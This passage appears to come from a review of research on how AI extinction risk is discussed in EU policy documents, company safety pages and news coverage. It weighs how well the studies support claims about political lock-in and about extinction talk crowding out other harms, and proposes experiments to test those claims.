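Many of these researchers are interested in the effects of AI talk, but none of them measured any. Bareis and colleagues say talk of catastrophe is already creating "political lock-in effects". They point to a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, though repeating a warning is not the same as acting on it. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used language-processing software and close reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the time of ChatGPT and the AI Act. The themes they single out, which do not include extinction, are cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education, and harms that spread because so many people use the same systems.

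De and colleagues say they do not know how readers respond to company documents, and suggest surveys and experiments to find out. In one inexpensive experiment, researchers could show some people a safety page that compares AI with nuclear power and others the same page without the comparison, then ask both groups who should be in charge of testing. If the metaphor works as De and colleagues suspect, the first group should be more willing to leave testing to the company, but the comparison might instead lead them to ask for a government inspector.

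Researchers could use newspaper collections like the one Anthis and colleagues built to check the common complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms. They could compare monthly counts of articles about extinction and about biased or faulty systems, before and after the spring of 2023. The complaint would gain support if coverage of present harms fell as coverage of extinction rose, and lose support if both rose together. However, coverage of present harms could also fall for other reasons.

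Anthis and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, in which Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare. That growth came before both ChatGPT and the 2023 statement, so neither can explain it.

### Findings that recur

Bareis and colleagues, Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, and Anthis and colleagues all found people comparing AI with human beings. Several of the studies also describe a sense of urgency and the difficulty of saying who is responsible when something goes wrong. Anthis and colleagues' interviewees struggled with that difficulty, as well as with keeping up with the news, explaining AI to other people, and weighing conflicting goals.

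Some of the researchers who agree did not reach their conclusions independently. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues take part of their argument about hidden human agency from earlier work by Jascha Bareis and, like Bareis and colleagues, rely on Gebru and Torres. De and colleagues draw on Shazeda Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than the number of papers suggests. Anthis and colleagues provide better confirmation because they used different methods and started from their own data, turning to sociological work on how people interpret events only after they had begun collecting that data.

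The claim that talk of extinction crowds out other dangers has much less support. De and colleagues found companies writing about bias, misinformation and misuse as well as catastrophe, often in the same documents. Anthis and colleagues found interviewees and journalists arguing about how AI works, what it is and how fast to build it, and extinction was only one of the issues.
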